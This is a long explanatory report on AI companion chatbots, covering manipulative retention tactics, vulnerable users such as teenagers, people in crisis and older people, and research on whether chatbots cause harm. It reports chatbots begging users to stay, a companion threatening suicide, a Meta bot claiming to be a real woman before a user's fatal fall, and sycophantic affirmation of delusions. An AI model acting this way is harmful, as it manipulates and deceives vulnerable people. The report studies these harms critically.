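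Companions also exploit the same habit before the user tries to leave, by asking follow-up questions. Chen and Hiniker's interviewees described companions that ended nearly every message with one. When a man told his companion on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, that its words had made him feel better, it asked him to say more about how he felt now. Follow-up questions are often part of good conversation, so a single one wouldn't look like a dark pattern, but the practice becomes one when the companion never stops asking them.

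### Memory

Of the features that make a companion app harder to leave, memory is probably the one users value most. One of the women Chen and Hiniker interviewed said her companion would suddenly mention a small detail from days or weeks before, which made her feel he cared about her. Another grew fonder of her companion as the app kept records and adapted to her. A rival app would have to start from nothing, so leaving means giving up the shared history.

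Memory also lets a companion claim to have missed a user. When the second woman logged in again several years after leaving, her companion told her it had missed her. These programs only produce text in response to inputs, so the companion had not been waiting for her, but stored details can make the claim feel true.

Some apps sell access to these memories. In Paradot, a researcher saw a notice that the character was creating memories, tapped to read them and got an offer to upgrade. Rauh and colleagues also found that apps made misleading claims about what their characters could do, including that they had "infinite" memory.

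### Messages nobody asked for

Most dark patterns in conversation work only while the user is chatting, but notifications reach people who have already left. A companion chatbot's notifications can look like messages from someone who is thinking of the user.

Linky sent its test user dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive. It was hard to tell which came from AI characters and which from human users, and turning them off involved at least four settings on two screens. Linky and Paradot also gave users in-app virtual money for enabling notifications. Three of the five apps tested gave daily rewards for logging in.

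One woman Chen and Hiniker interviewed had a human boyfriend as well as an AI companion. While she was visiting her boyfriend's city, the companion sent notifications asking where she was and why she was with a person instead of with him, which she disliked. Whoever was responsible for the messages, they arrived while she was with someone else, when a companion's notifications compete most with a human relationship.

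### Paid intimacy

Companies can charge users directly for closeness to a character. Linky, Replika and Paradot assign levels to the user's "relationship" with a character, and certain actions raise the level and unlock features such as more "intimacy". All five apps in the audit sell virtual money, which makes it harder to tell what things cost. Replika places the character behind its subscription screen, and the character expresses pleasure when the user buys something for it.

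All five companion apps delayed telling users that a feature cost money until they had begun to use it. This is a problem because someone who has spent an hour getting close to a character is in a worse position to refuse than someone who saw the price at the start. Charging for a companion is not wrong in itself, since running one costs money and adults may pay for romance or erotica if they like.

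Sexual content can add to the pressure. HiWaifu and Linky showed it on the first screen, whether or not the user had looked for it. Products from much larger companies also include it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* describes an xAI companion character that pushes sexually explicit role-play. Some of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed wanted sexual content, and one chose an app for it. Another interviewee repeatedly told her companion to stop, but it apologised and then began again.

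### Message limits in the middle of a quarrel

Many chatbots limit the number of free messages a user can send each day. Martin reached such a limit at four in the morning and paid to continue. Limits are an ordinary way to price a service, and for someone working on a spreadsheet they are a nuisance, but reaching one during an emotional exchange can feel like being cut off from someone.

One woman's account shows how a chatbot's behavior can make a user reach her usage limit sooner. When she argued with her AI boyfriend, he would angrily block her, and she had to win him back. "But when you're arguing, you'll use up your limits really fast," she told Chen and Hiniker, and then she had to pay for more.

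This is one person's experience on one app, and nobody has shown that the company tuned its characters to start arguments. An outsider could look for signs of this by running many test accounts and checking whether arguments become more common as the free messages run out. The company could check much more easily using its own records.

### What an audit can and cannot show

An audit of outputs is good evidence of how a product behaves in normal use. De Freitas and colleagues got such replies with only a few friendly exchanges and a goodbye, so a company could hardly say that they appear only in response to trick prompts. Audits can also compare products, and the large difference between PolyBuzz and Flourish suggests that the behaviour is avoidable.

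The evidence on causes is much weaker. A clinging reply could come from the model's training, the company's hidden instructions or whoever wrote the character. When one of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees tried to end a relationship with her AI companion, it threatened suicide. Another user had created that character, basing it on someone in a book who had a mental illness. The company supplied the model and could have blocked such a threat, but failing to block it is different from writing it into the product. De Freitas and colleagues leave open how the tactics arise and whether designers know how common they are.

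An audit with simulated users also can't measure effects on real ones, such as lost sleep, and Rauh and colleagues' short walk-throughs could not capture effects that build up over months. They sent each app only one message saying that they were going to unsubscribe and delete it. Nomi's character begged them to stay, while HiWaifu's showed a little hurt and then walked away. The apps also change often, so results from November 2025 may no longer hold.

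### Is this what users want?

A company could reply, with some justification, that its customers came for affection and that someone who chose a romantic chatbot may not want a brisk goodbye. One man knew that his companion was virtual but was "deeply, deeply moved" when it said it wished it could cook for him. A woman travelling alone said that her companion's invented story about eating at a nearby restaurant had stopped her feeling lonely.

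Curiosity, rather than enjoyment, seems to have kept people chatting after a reluctant goodbye. In the experiment that varied the length of the chat, participants expected about as much enjoyment from continuing after "one more thing" as after a neutral goodbye (57 and 58 points out of 100 in the longer chats). Only their curiosity was higher, at 68 against 52. After the Jessie experiment, participants on Reddit called the chatbot "clingy", "whiny" and "possessive", and one compared it to an abusive former partner.

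These people had known Jessie for 15 minutes, and the researchers had told them when to say goodbye. Someone in love with a companion might enjoy being begged to stay. The attached users Chen and Hiniker interviewed had mixed feelings. One 20-year-old thought the $40 he spent on a companion was worth it, but he also described trying to leave Kindroid, another companion app, and going back because the characters' moving faces seemed so lifelike. Another user had decided to delete her companion after an exam, but its farewell made her "second-guess everything".

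Many users want warmth from a companion chatbot, but that doesn't mean they want it to resist when they try to leave. It can say that it enjoyed the conversation and then let the person go. Chen and Hiniker recommend roughly this, along with matching the level of intimacy the user shows instead of always pushing for more.

### Does it help to notice?

These tactics would be less worrying if users could recognize and ignore them, and recognizing them does seem to help in some cases. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a summary of a later talk by De Freitas, reports that people who perceived an intent to manipulate were less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity.

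Curiosity puts people less on their guard than begging does. De Freitas says in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. That may be slightly too strong, because participants who read the "one more thing" reply did, when asked directly, rate it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. However, it made them no more inclined to leave the app.

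Knowing that a chatbot is a machine does little to protect users. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, tells Karpas that almost all users know this, but that knowing it does not change how their brains respond.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues distinguish more clearly between noticing manipulation and resisting it. In their experiment, participants could flag any message that seemed manipulative, but 80% never flagged any of the scripted manipulations. They were best at noticing when a chatbot claimed to have human memories or sensations, flagging 14% of such messages, but still followed its suggestion 73% of the time.

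One kind of warning reduced how often people followed the chatbot's steering. When a cartoon dog barked at a suspicious message and showed a note that users could dismiss, they followed the steering 53.7% of the time, compared with 71.7% without any warning. They flagged no more messages than the others and reported no greater awareness of manipulation. Making people type a response to the warning before they could continue seemed to help less, at 63.0%, which was not reliably different from the rate without a warning. Even with the more effective warning, people followed the steering more than half the time in choices about hotels and work presentations, with a chatbot they had no reason to be emotionally attached to.

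## Which users are most at risk?

Researchers have better data on teenagers than on the other groups that worry clinicians and regulators. For people in a mental health crisis, the main figures come from OpenAI. Neither the surveys of teenagers nor OpenAI's figures provide any information about older people or people with intellectual disabilities. Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst at the US Congressional Research Service, writes that much of what is known about people's interactions with chatbots comes from short-term studies or company disclosures.

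### Children and teenagers

Younger teenagers seem worse than older ones at judging when not to use a chatbot. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 15- to 18-year-olds were more likely than 13- and 14-year-olds to say they avoided AI when it might stop them learning a skill. Children under 13 have even less experience, and US privacy rules are meant to keep them off most apps.

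Many children use chatbots. Maheux and colleagues analysed device records from September 2024 to April 2025 for 6,488 children aged 4 to 17 whose parents had installed a monitoring app. Half of the 15- to 17-year-olds had used an AI app, as had 20.5% of those aged 10 to 12 and 9.4% of those aged 8 and 9. Seven of the 17 most popular apps were marketed as companions, but at most about 6.5% of the children used any of those seven.

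Most of the children used AI very little. The median user spent about 11 seconds a day, while the mean was 2.37 minutes, about 13 times as much, because a few children used it heavily. The heaviest user averaged nearly three hours a day. These times are probably too low, since the method mostly counted typing and would have missed much of the time spent reading or talking aloud. Parents who install monitoring software may also supervise their children more closely than other parents do.

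OpenAI's own figures for ChatGPT show a similar pattern. In October 2026 the company said that teenagers spent an average of under 15 minutes a day on it, and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). In a school with 1,000 ChatGPT users, 2% would be 20 pupils, and the average doesn't measure how those pupils are doing.

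Time spent on chatbots is only a rough guide to risk, so researchers also ask teenagers what they use them for. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% used chatbots, 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Only about half of parents said their teenager used chatbots, so some evidently don't know.

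The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives a higher figure. Its *Science & Tech Spotlight* on AI chatbots and mental health (November 2026) reports that nearly one fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. That would be about 8 million of the roughly 42 million Americans in that age range. The figure matches a survey of 1,009 people by the research organisation RAND, described in Advisory Board's *AMA sounds the alarm over youths turning to AI* (2026), in which 19.2% said they had asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed.

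RAND's sample was older than Pew's, which may explain part of the gap. In an earlier survey by researchers from RAND, Brown and Harvard, one in eight young people said they had sought such advice, most commonly those aged 18 to 21 (Brown University School of Public Health, *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots*, 2025). RAND's and Pew's questions also differ, and feeling nervous before an exam is much more common than needing emotional support. Estimates for other populations are higher. Wei (2025), a psychiatrist, told a US House committee that recent surveys put the share of people using large language models for mental health at roughly 25% to 50%.

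These figures don't show how many people came to harm, and some of the 8 million probably got sensible advice that they couldn't have got elsewhere. A survey researcher interviewed in *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Powell, 2026) thinks chatbots may help make up for a shortage of clinicians if their advice is sound. GAO is more cautious, noting that the US Food and Drug Administration has not authorised any chatbot for mental health care and that experts think it is too early to use one in place of a professional.

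### People with suicidal thoughts

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, but thought her job search was the cause. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes how her family confronted this after her death.

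People often hide suicidal thoughts from those close to them, and a chatbot lets them talk about these thoughts without anyone finding out. That may bring some relief, but a chatbot can't come round, ring a doctor or stay the night as a friend could, so it has to persuade the user to contact someone. In research reported by Nix (2026) in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help.

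People without access to care may depend on chatbots most. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) attributes much of the use of chatbots for mental health to loneliness, a shortage of providers and a lack of insurance cover. People who use a chatbot because they have no therapist cannot check its advice with one.

### People prone to psychosis or mania

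Psychosis can involve firmly held false beliefs, for example that strangers are sending the person messages. Mania can bring grand plans, little sleep and great confidence. In both, it helps if the people around the person express some doubt. A sycophantic chatbot may instead agree with the person, and it is available overnight, when friends are asleep.

CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* explains that delusions can grow when a chatbot affirms grandiose, paranoid or imaginary ideas, and collects accounts from ChatGPT users who say this happened to them. These accounts make the mechanism plausible, but they don't show how many people it affects or how many of them would have become ill anyway.

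A chatbot can respond better than this. OpenAI has published an example in which a user believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply takes the fear seriously, says plainly that no aircraft can do that, and suggests talking to a doctor or someone the user trusts.

### How many people are in crisis?

That example appears in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which also estimates the percentage of users who show signs of trouble in a given week. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have published newer percentages, so the last column assumes that they have not changed.

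| What the user's messages indicate | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent, stated explicitly | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

OpenAI warns that its estimates "may change materially" as its methods improve. The main difficulty is that the signs it looks for are rare. Suppose that 500 out of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand other users would flag 400 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. Counting every flag would give 0.14% of users, nearly three times the true figure of 0.05%. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms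 to catch enough real cases, but it does not say how many occur. The estimates could also be too low, because some people in danger never mention it or disguise what they mean.

One user can show several of these signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. At 800 million users, the total could be between 1.2 million and just under 3 million people. A weekly rate of 0.15% could also mean a yearly rate from 0.15%, if the same people turned up every week, to nearly 8%, if they were different people each week.

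Estimates of how many users are at risk depend even more on definitions than on arithmetic. Public Citizen cites a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that about 1,500 suicidal people a week might be talking to ChatGPT. The company's later estimate was 800 times as high. Altman started from the number of people who die by suicide, whereas the later estimate counts people whose messages suggest a suicidal plan or intention, most of whom will not die by suicide.

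Even if the true number were a tenth of the company's estimate, more than 100,000 people a week would be telling ChatGPT about suicidal plans or intentions. But the company's figures cannot show whether ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, or whether its users are more troubled than other people.

### Lonely and bereaved people

Lonely people have a reason to like a companion that is always free to talk, and they have fewer people around them to notice if it goes wrong. Nearly a third of US adults felt lonely at least once a week, according to Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app?* (2025).

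Loneliness alone does not put someone at high risk from a chatbot. OpenAI's category of emotional reliance is much narrower than loneliness, covering signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI estimated that about one in 670 weekly ChatGPT users showed such signs. The rate might well be higher on companion apps, which people choose for closeness, but the estimate does not include them.

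Public Citizen cites market data showing 118 million downloads of companion apps in 2024. Among adult users, 65% were aged 18 to 24 and about two thirds were male. The data leave out anyone under 18, and downloads can exceed the number of users because one person can try several apps.

In another Pew survey, more Americans said chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental health support than said they help (Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them*). The survey measured public opinion, not outcomes. According to a commentary in Psychiatric Times (2026), early evidence suggests that replacing human company with a chatbot may make it harder to return to human relationships, which would be especially dangerous for people who have few relationships left.

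Bereaved people may also be at risk. A widow might ask a companion chatbot to imitate her husband, then feel as if he has died again when she deletes it or loses it in an update. Pew's questions about teenagers and OpenAI's three categories don't identify bereaved people separately, so neither source shows how often this happens.

### Older people and people with cognitive impairments

Thongbue Wongbandue, known as Bue, was a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey. He had struggled with cognitive difficulties since having a stroke at 68, according to Harrison Dupré in *Man Falls in Love With an AI Chatbot*. In 2025 he began exchanging romantic messages with "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that was a variant of a character the company had created with the celebrity Kendall Jenner.

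Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025) reports that the chatbot repeatedly told him it was a real woman, invited him to its apartment and gave him an address. One message read, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" He packed a suitcase and hurried out in the dark to catch a train. He fell near a car park on a university campus, injuring his head and neck, and died after three days on life support. Meta declined to comment to Reuters on his death.

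The chats carried disclaimers saying that Billie was not a real person, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?*. To be protected by them, the man would have had to notice them, remember them and believe them over the chatbot's own claim to be real. That is a lot to expect of someone whose memory or judgement is impaired. Most users know that a chatbot is a machine, but a product with many millions of users will also reach people who don't.

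The fall was an accident, but the case shows that a chatbot's false claim to be human can lead someone to leave home to meet it. A single death cannot show how common such deceptions are. The surveys by Pew and RAND stop at ages 17 and 21, and OpenAI gives no breakdown by age, so their data don't show how many older users are in a similar position.

Older people would also lose some benefits if they were kept away from chatbots. Psychiatric Times suggests that companion chatbots can help them manage their medication, keep appointments and avoid loneliness. A chatbot can remind someone to take a pill without flirting or pretending to be a real person.

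### People with intellectual disabilities

An estimated one in a hundred people have an intellectual disability, meaning lasting difficulty with reasoning and everyday skills that begins in childhood. Some would find it harder to spot a false claim, judge a subscription offer or realise that friendly messages come from software. Some also have few friends, or have learned to go along with whoever sounds confident. These factors are reasons to expect greater risk, but they don't measure it.

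The main research on chatbot use has hardly covered this group. Pew reports results by race, ethnicity, gender and household income, but not by disability. Maheux and colleagues used monitoring data that include little about a child beyond the year of birth. OpenAI looks for signs of a crisis, but someone who is being steadily persuaded to pay for a companion may never show them.

Psychiatric Times suggests that chatbots could help people with social anxiety, autism or communication difficulties practise conversation safely. These conditions differ from intellectual disability, though some people have both. Evidence about an articulate autistic adult is of little use in judging how chatbots affect someone who needs help to read a bill.

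### Can anyone become vulnerable?

Martin, the electrician whose wife had left him, was lonely that week but otherwise belonged to none of these groups. Two theories might explain cases like his.

In *Unregulated emotional risks of AI wellness apps*, De Freitas and Cohen (2025) argue that these apps can foster extreme attachments resembling those between people, and single out two dangers. One is ambiguous loss, a grief without a clear ending, which may follow when a company changes or withdraws a companion that still seems to exist in some form. The other is dysfunctional dependence, in which someone keeps using an app despite seeing that it is bad for them. Both can affect people who had no diagnosis when they started using the app, so a check at sign-up would miss them.

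Natali Helberger, a law professor in Amsterdam, and colleagues go further in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (2022), concluding that digital markets can make anyone vulnerable. This is broader than European law's category of the vulnerable consumer. They trace the vulnerability to an imbalance of power between sellers and customers. An online seller designs the shop, watches how each customer behaves in it and keeps adjusting it, so the seller can find or create the moment when a particular customer is easiest to persuade. Customers cannot see this happening and cannot do the same to the seller.

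They wrote before ChatGPT, but their description fits a chatbot better than it fits most websites, because users tell a chatbot in their own words what is worrying them. The experiments on flattery by Cheng and colleagues also support them. Cheng and colleagues did not recruit people for being ill or lonely, but flattery made their participants less willing to apologise.

However, being less willing to apologise is far less serious than Wongbandue's death. Almost anyone can be susceptible to a chatbot's influence, but that does not mean everyone runs the same risk of serious harm.

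### Does protecting everyone help those most in need?

A law that treated every user as vulnerable could treat adults like children. Someone who enjoys an affectionate companion, knows what it is and can afford it might reasonably resent being told to take breaks or prove that they are well. Such a law could also spread help across too many people. If a trained person spent ten minutes on each of the 1.2 million people a week whose messages suggest suicidal plans, the work would take 200,000 hours a week, or 5,000 full-time staff. Doing the same for all 800 million users would take more than three million staff.

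Protecting only the people most at risk requires a company to identify them. With rare conditions it will often be wrong, so some healthy people get unwanted crisis messages while others in danger get nothing. Rules based on a diagnosis or on old age could also shut people out of products that help them. A system that recognises lonely or gullible users to protect them could also be used to sell to them. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model learned to exploit the susceptible 2% of users because it could distinguish them from everyone else.

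Banning adults from using companion chatbots is more paternalistic than banning companies from designing the chatbots to keep users online with emotional pleas, because the design rule mostly limits the company's freedom. Design rules can also cover everyone without taking up nurses' time, which leaves scarce human help for people who show signs of crisis. Children can have stricter settings by default.

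The theories of Helberger and of De Freitas and Cohen are therefore more convincing as arguments for changing products than as ways of deciding who gets a counsellor. A rule that a chatbot must never claim to be human when someone sincerely asks would barely inconvenience most users, although it might spoil the story for fans of role-play. It could have protected Wongbandue without Meta needing to know about his stroke.

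## Do chatbots cause the harm, or do troubled people use them more?

Heavy chatbot users often report worse mental health than light users, but that alone doesn't show that chatbots harm them. The difference could also come from what researchers call selection. People who are lonely or can't sleep have more reason to talk to a chatbot, and would be among the heaviest users even if it had no effect on them.

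If Martin had been surveyed on the Saturday after his long night, he would have reported that he had just spent three hours with a chatbot and felt dreadful. His wife had left him on Wednesday, which could explain both. The chatbot may still have made things worse, but to know how much, we would have to know how the same weekend would have gone without it.

Selection can also make chatbots look safer than they are. If people delete a companion chatbot that upsets them, a later survey of its users will mostly include those it suits.

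A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people to groups at random. With enough people, the groups start out about equally lonely, so a clear difference at the end probably comes from what the researchers assigned. The problem remains for anything the participants chose for themselves.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The best-known trial comes from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use GPT-4o for four weeks. They assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a type of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal). They then measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

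In the first version of the paper, people with a voice chatbot seemed a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but this advantage was smaller among heavy users. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who had open-ended ones. Some of these comparisons adjusted for time spent using the chatbot, which weakens them because the assigned chatbot could itself affect that time. A later version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

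The more consistent result was that people who used the chatbot more ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people. But the researchers asked everyone to use it for at least five minutes a day, and some people chose to use it more. Because participants chose how much to use it, this result is as open to selection bias as one from an ordinary survey. For example, a participant whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to the chatbot for longer and felt lonelier because of the breakup.

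The study also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants were less lonely and socialised less at the end than at the start, but we can't tell whether GPT-4o contributed to either change.

A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), looked at how people use ChatGPT outside a trial. The researchers used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support, without anyone reading the conversations. They also had survey answers from 4,076 people. They compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

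Most users in the study talked to ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways, and a small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Power users were only slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend. This is good evidence that emotional use is concentrated in a few people, so an average over all users is a poor guide to their experience. The findings don't show whether ChatGPT made those people dependent, since they, like the other users, chose how much to use it.

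### What happens when researchers change the chatbot's warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomised how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user, which is closer to what worries regulators. In Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, they found a pattern of internal activity that made it seek such a relationship, for example by claiming feelings or sharing "personal" stories. They added or subtracted this pattern to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm.

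The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the versions and to conversations about either emotional matters or politics. These participants talked with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

The warmer versions were more engaging at first, by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. People with the warmer versions showed more attachment, feeling about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this gap widened over the month. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that typical models released in 2025 were not much less warm than those.

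The chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on people's health. Emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ from one another) between the warmer and colder versions, and the difference in social health was too small to distinguish from zero. People who discussed emotional matters ended up slightly worse off emotionally than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. This seems to be because talking about politics did people some good, rather than because emotional talk hurt them, but that explanation relies on a comparison with the single-conversation group, to which people were not randomly assigned.

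In 23% of participants, sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month while liking for the chatbot fell, a pattern Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person developed this pattern for every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional, as they would be with a companion app.

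This is the strongest evidence so far that a chatbot's design can cause attachment, because the researchers assigned each participant a design. However, the pattern is far from clinical addiction. Someone would fit it if each week they found the chatbot slightly duller but felt slightly sadder about losing it. The trial also lasted only a month, used a general sample, and had researchers monitoring participants' welfare.

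### Evidence that chatbots help

Some of the evidence of benefit is also experimental, but the 2024 experiments in which companions reduced loneliness followed people for a week at most. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt better straight after talking to the warmer versions, but this effect shrank over the month and left no lasting improvement. So companions can relieve loneliness briefly, which has some value, but nobody has shown that they cure it.

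The case for purpose-built therapy chatbots is stronger. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of a generative AI chatbot for American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Symptoms fell significantly more among people who used the chatbot than among those on a waiting list. Other randomised trials of mental health chatbots have also tended to show small to moderate reductions in distress.

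A waiting list is a weak comparison because people on it get no treatment and know it. Some of the improvement may come from regular attention or from expecting to feel better. But for someone without a therapist, no treatment may be the realistic alternative, which would make the comparison appropriate. The program was built for treatment, so we can't assume that an ordinary assistant or a flirtatious companion would have the same effect.

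Moore and colleagues also mention a comparison in which people rated chatbots' replies as more empathetic than therapists'. This is weaker evidence of benefit than it sounds, because participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues also gave higher ratings to flattery that made them less willing to apologise.

### A year with Character.AI

Trials have lasted weeks, but some people have used companions for years. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users in the United States and reached 439 of them again about a year later. A quarter of the 439 had stopped using chatbots.

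People who used Character.AI intensively at the first survey tended to use it more for companionship and tell it more about themselves a year later. Those who were more engaged with it at the second survey had lower well-being, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier well-being. They also spent less time with other people in person. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI companions may lower well-being by displacing human company.

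That may be right, but the survey can't establish it. The researchers didn't measure time with other people until the second survey, when they also measured chatbot use and well-being. Someone who moved to a new city between the surveys might have lost their friends before turning to Character.AI. How much people used Character.AI at the start wasn't directly linked to their well-being a year later.

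The effects were also small. For someone one standard deviation above average in intensity of use, less human contact accounted for about 0.02 standard deviations of lower well-being. Human contact did not explain a further 0.06, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The paper's claim that lost human contact "mainly" explains the link is therefore too strong.

Nearly 63% of the original participants did not return, many because they had left the site the researchers recruited them from. Happier people and more intensive users were less likely to come back. The researchers adjusted for this, but no adjustment can show what happened to the people who dropped out. The researchers also did not know which models Character.AI was running or when it changed them.

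### How an average of zero can hide serious harm

The average effects in these studies are close to zero, but that doesn't necessarily mean chatbots do little harm. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot for a month and we measure their well-being on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What happens to them | Number of people | Change for each person | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing much | 900 | 0 | 0 |
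| They feel a little better | 90 | +5 | +450 |
| They become seriously ill | 10 | −45 | −450 |
| Everyone together | 1,000 | 0 on average | 0 |

The average change is exactly zero, even though ten people are seriously ill. If nobody had felt better, the average score would still have fallen by only 0.45 points, or 0.03 standard deviations if scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The trial by Kirk and colleagues could not have ruled out an effect that small, because its margin of error on emotional health was 0.05 standard deviations in either direction.

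Rarer harms are harder still to find. If a chatbot triggered a psychotic episode in one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users would have less than a 10% chance of including even one case. Among 900 million users, the same rate would mean 90,000 people. (These rates are invented, and the same arithmetic could hide a large benefit to a few people.)

Trials of this size can therefore detect common, mild effects. To study severe ones, researchers have had to start with people who were already ill and look back at their chatbot use, which again leaves open whether chatbots caused the harm or troubled people used them more.

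### Delusions in the clinic

Three case reports from 2026 show that chatbots can play different roles in an illness. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. He already had a diagnosis of psychosis when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot, so the chatbot can't have started his illness, but it may have interfered with his recovery.

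The order was different for a 13-year-old girl described in *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026). She arrived at hospital with delusions and hallucinations, and her parents found thousands of chatbot messages from the three months before. The chatbot had told her that someone she liked felt the same way, and had suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a cold, a mild fever and bouts of confusion, which can point to a physical illness, and her doctors ordered extensive tests.

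*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* attributes a patient's psychosis mainly to drugs. It describes the chatbot as one of several influences on the patient's behaviour, engagement with treatment and worsening mental state.

A careful doctor can sometimes judge what probably happened to one patient, and a court may have to. But *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, points out that reports of individual cases can suggest a mechanism without establishing that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Sceptics add that delusions have always drawn on the technology of the day. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* compares chatbots to radio and television, which earlier patients believed were sending them messages. The same commentary concedes that chatbots differ in an important way because they reply to the user.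 This means a chatbot can tell a user that a delusion is true, which a television could not do.

Health records cover many more patients. In *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Danish researchers searched the notes of a large psychiatric service for mentions of chatbots, including misspellings such as "ChatGBT". According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, they found 181 notes about 126 patients and judged that 38 of the patients had experienced potentially harmful consequences. The most common was worsened delusions, in 11 patients.

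The 38 patients were 0.07% of the service's roughly 54,000. The true share is probably higher, because a note could mention a chatbot only if the patient or clinician had brought it up. The study could not show that the chatbot caused the worsening, because a patient who is becoming manic may start chatting with it all night. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, overstates the evidence in claiming that chatbot use "directly led to" worsening illness.

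In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the Danish researchers, says we know enough to call chatbots risky for people with a severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That seems reasonable as medical advice, because asking a patient to be careful has little downside, even if the evidence would not convince a sceptic that chatbots cause harm.

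### Reports from people who say they were harmed

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe chatbots have harmed them or someone close to them. Clinicians identified delusions in 102 of the reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot reportedly endorsed the person's beliefs. More than half of all the reports mentioned isolation, about one in six mentioned a lost job, and four described a suicide. About two thirds involved ChatGPT.

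Of these people, 32% had an earlier psychiatric diagnosis on record, but that figure is probably too low. Among those who wrote about themselves, 55% mentioned a diagnosis, compared with only 9% of those whom a relative or friend wrote about, but the form for relatives didn't ask. The overall figure therefore doesn't show that most of the others had been well.

Reported harm often began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update and let ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, so the timing fits the idea that design played a part. The timing could also have a simpler explanation, because the support group collected these reports from August 2025 and people tend to report recent events. Morrin and colleagues present the reports as an early warning and say explicitly that the reports don't show how common such harm is or what caused it.

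### What the chat logs add

People's memories of a breakdown are unreliable, but a chat log preserves what each side said and in what order. Moore and colleagues obtained the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Some of the logs came through the same support group as the earlier study, so the two studies may include some of the same people. The logs contained 391,562 messages, and about four fifths of the conversations were with GPT-4o. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

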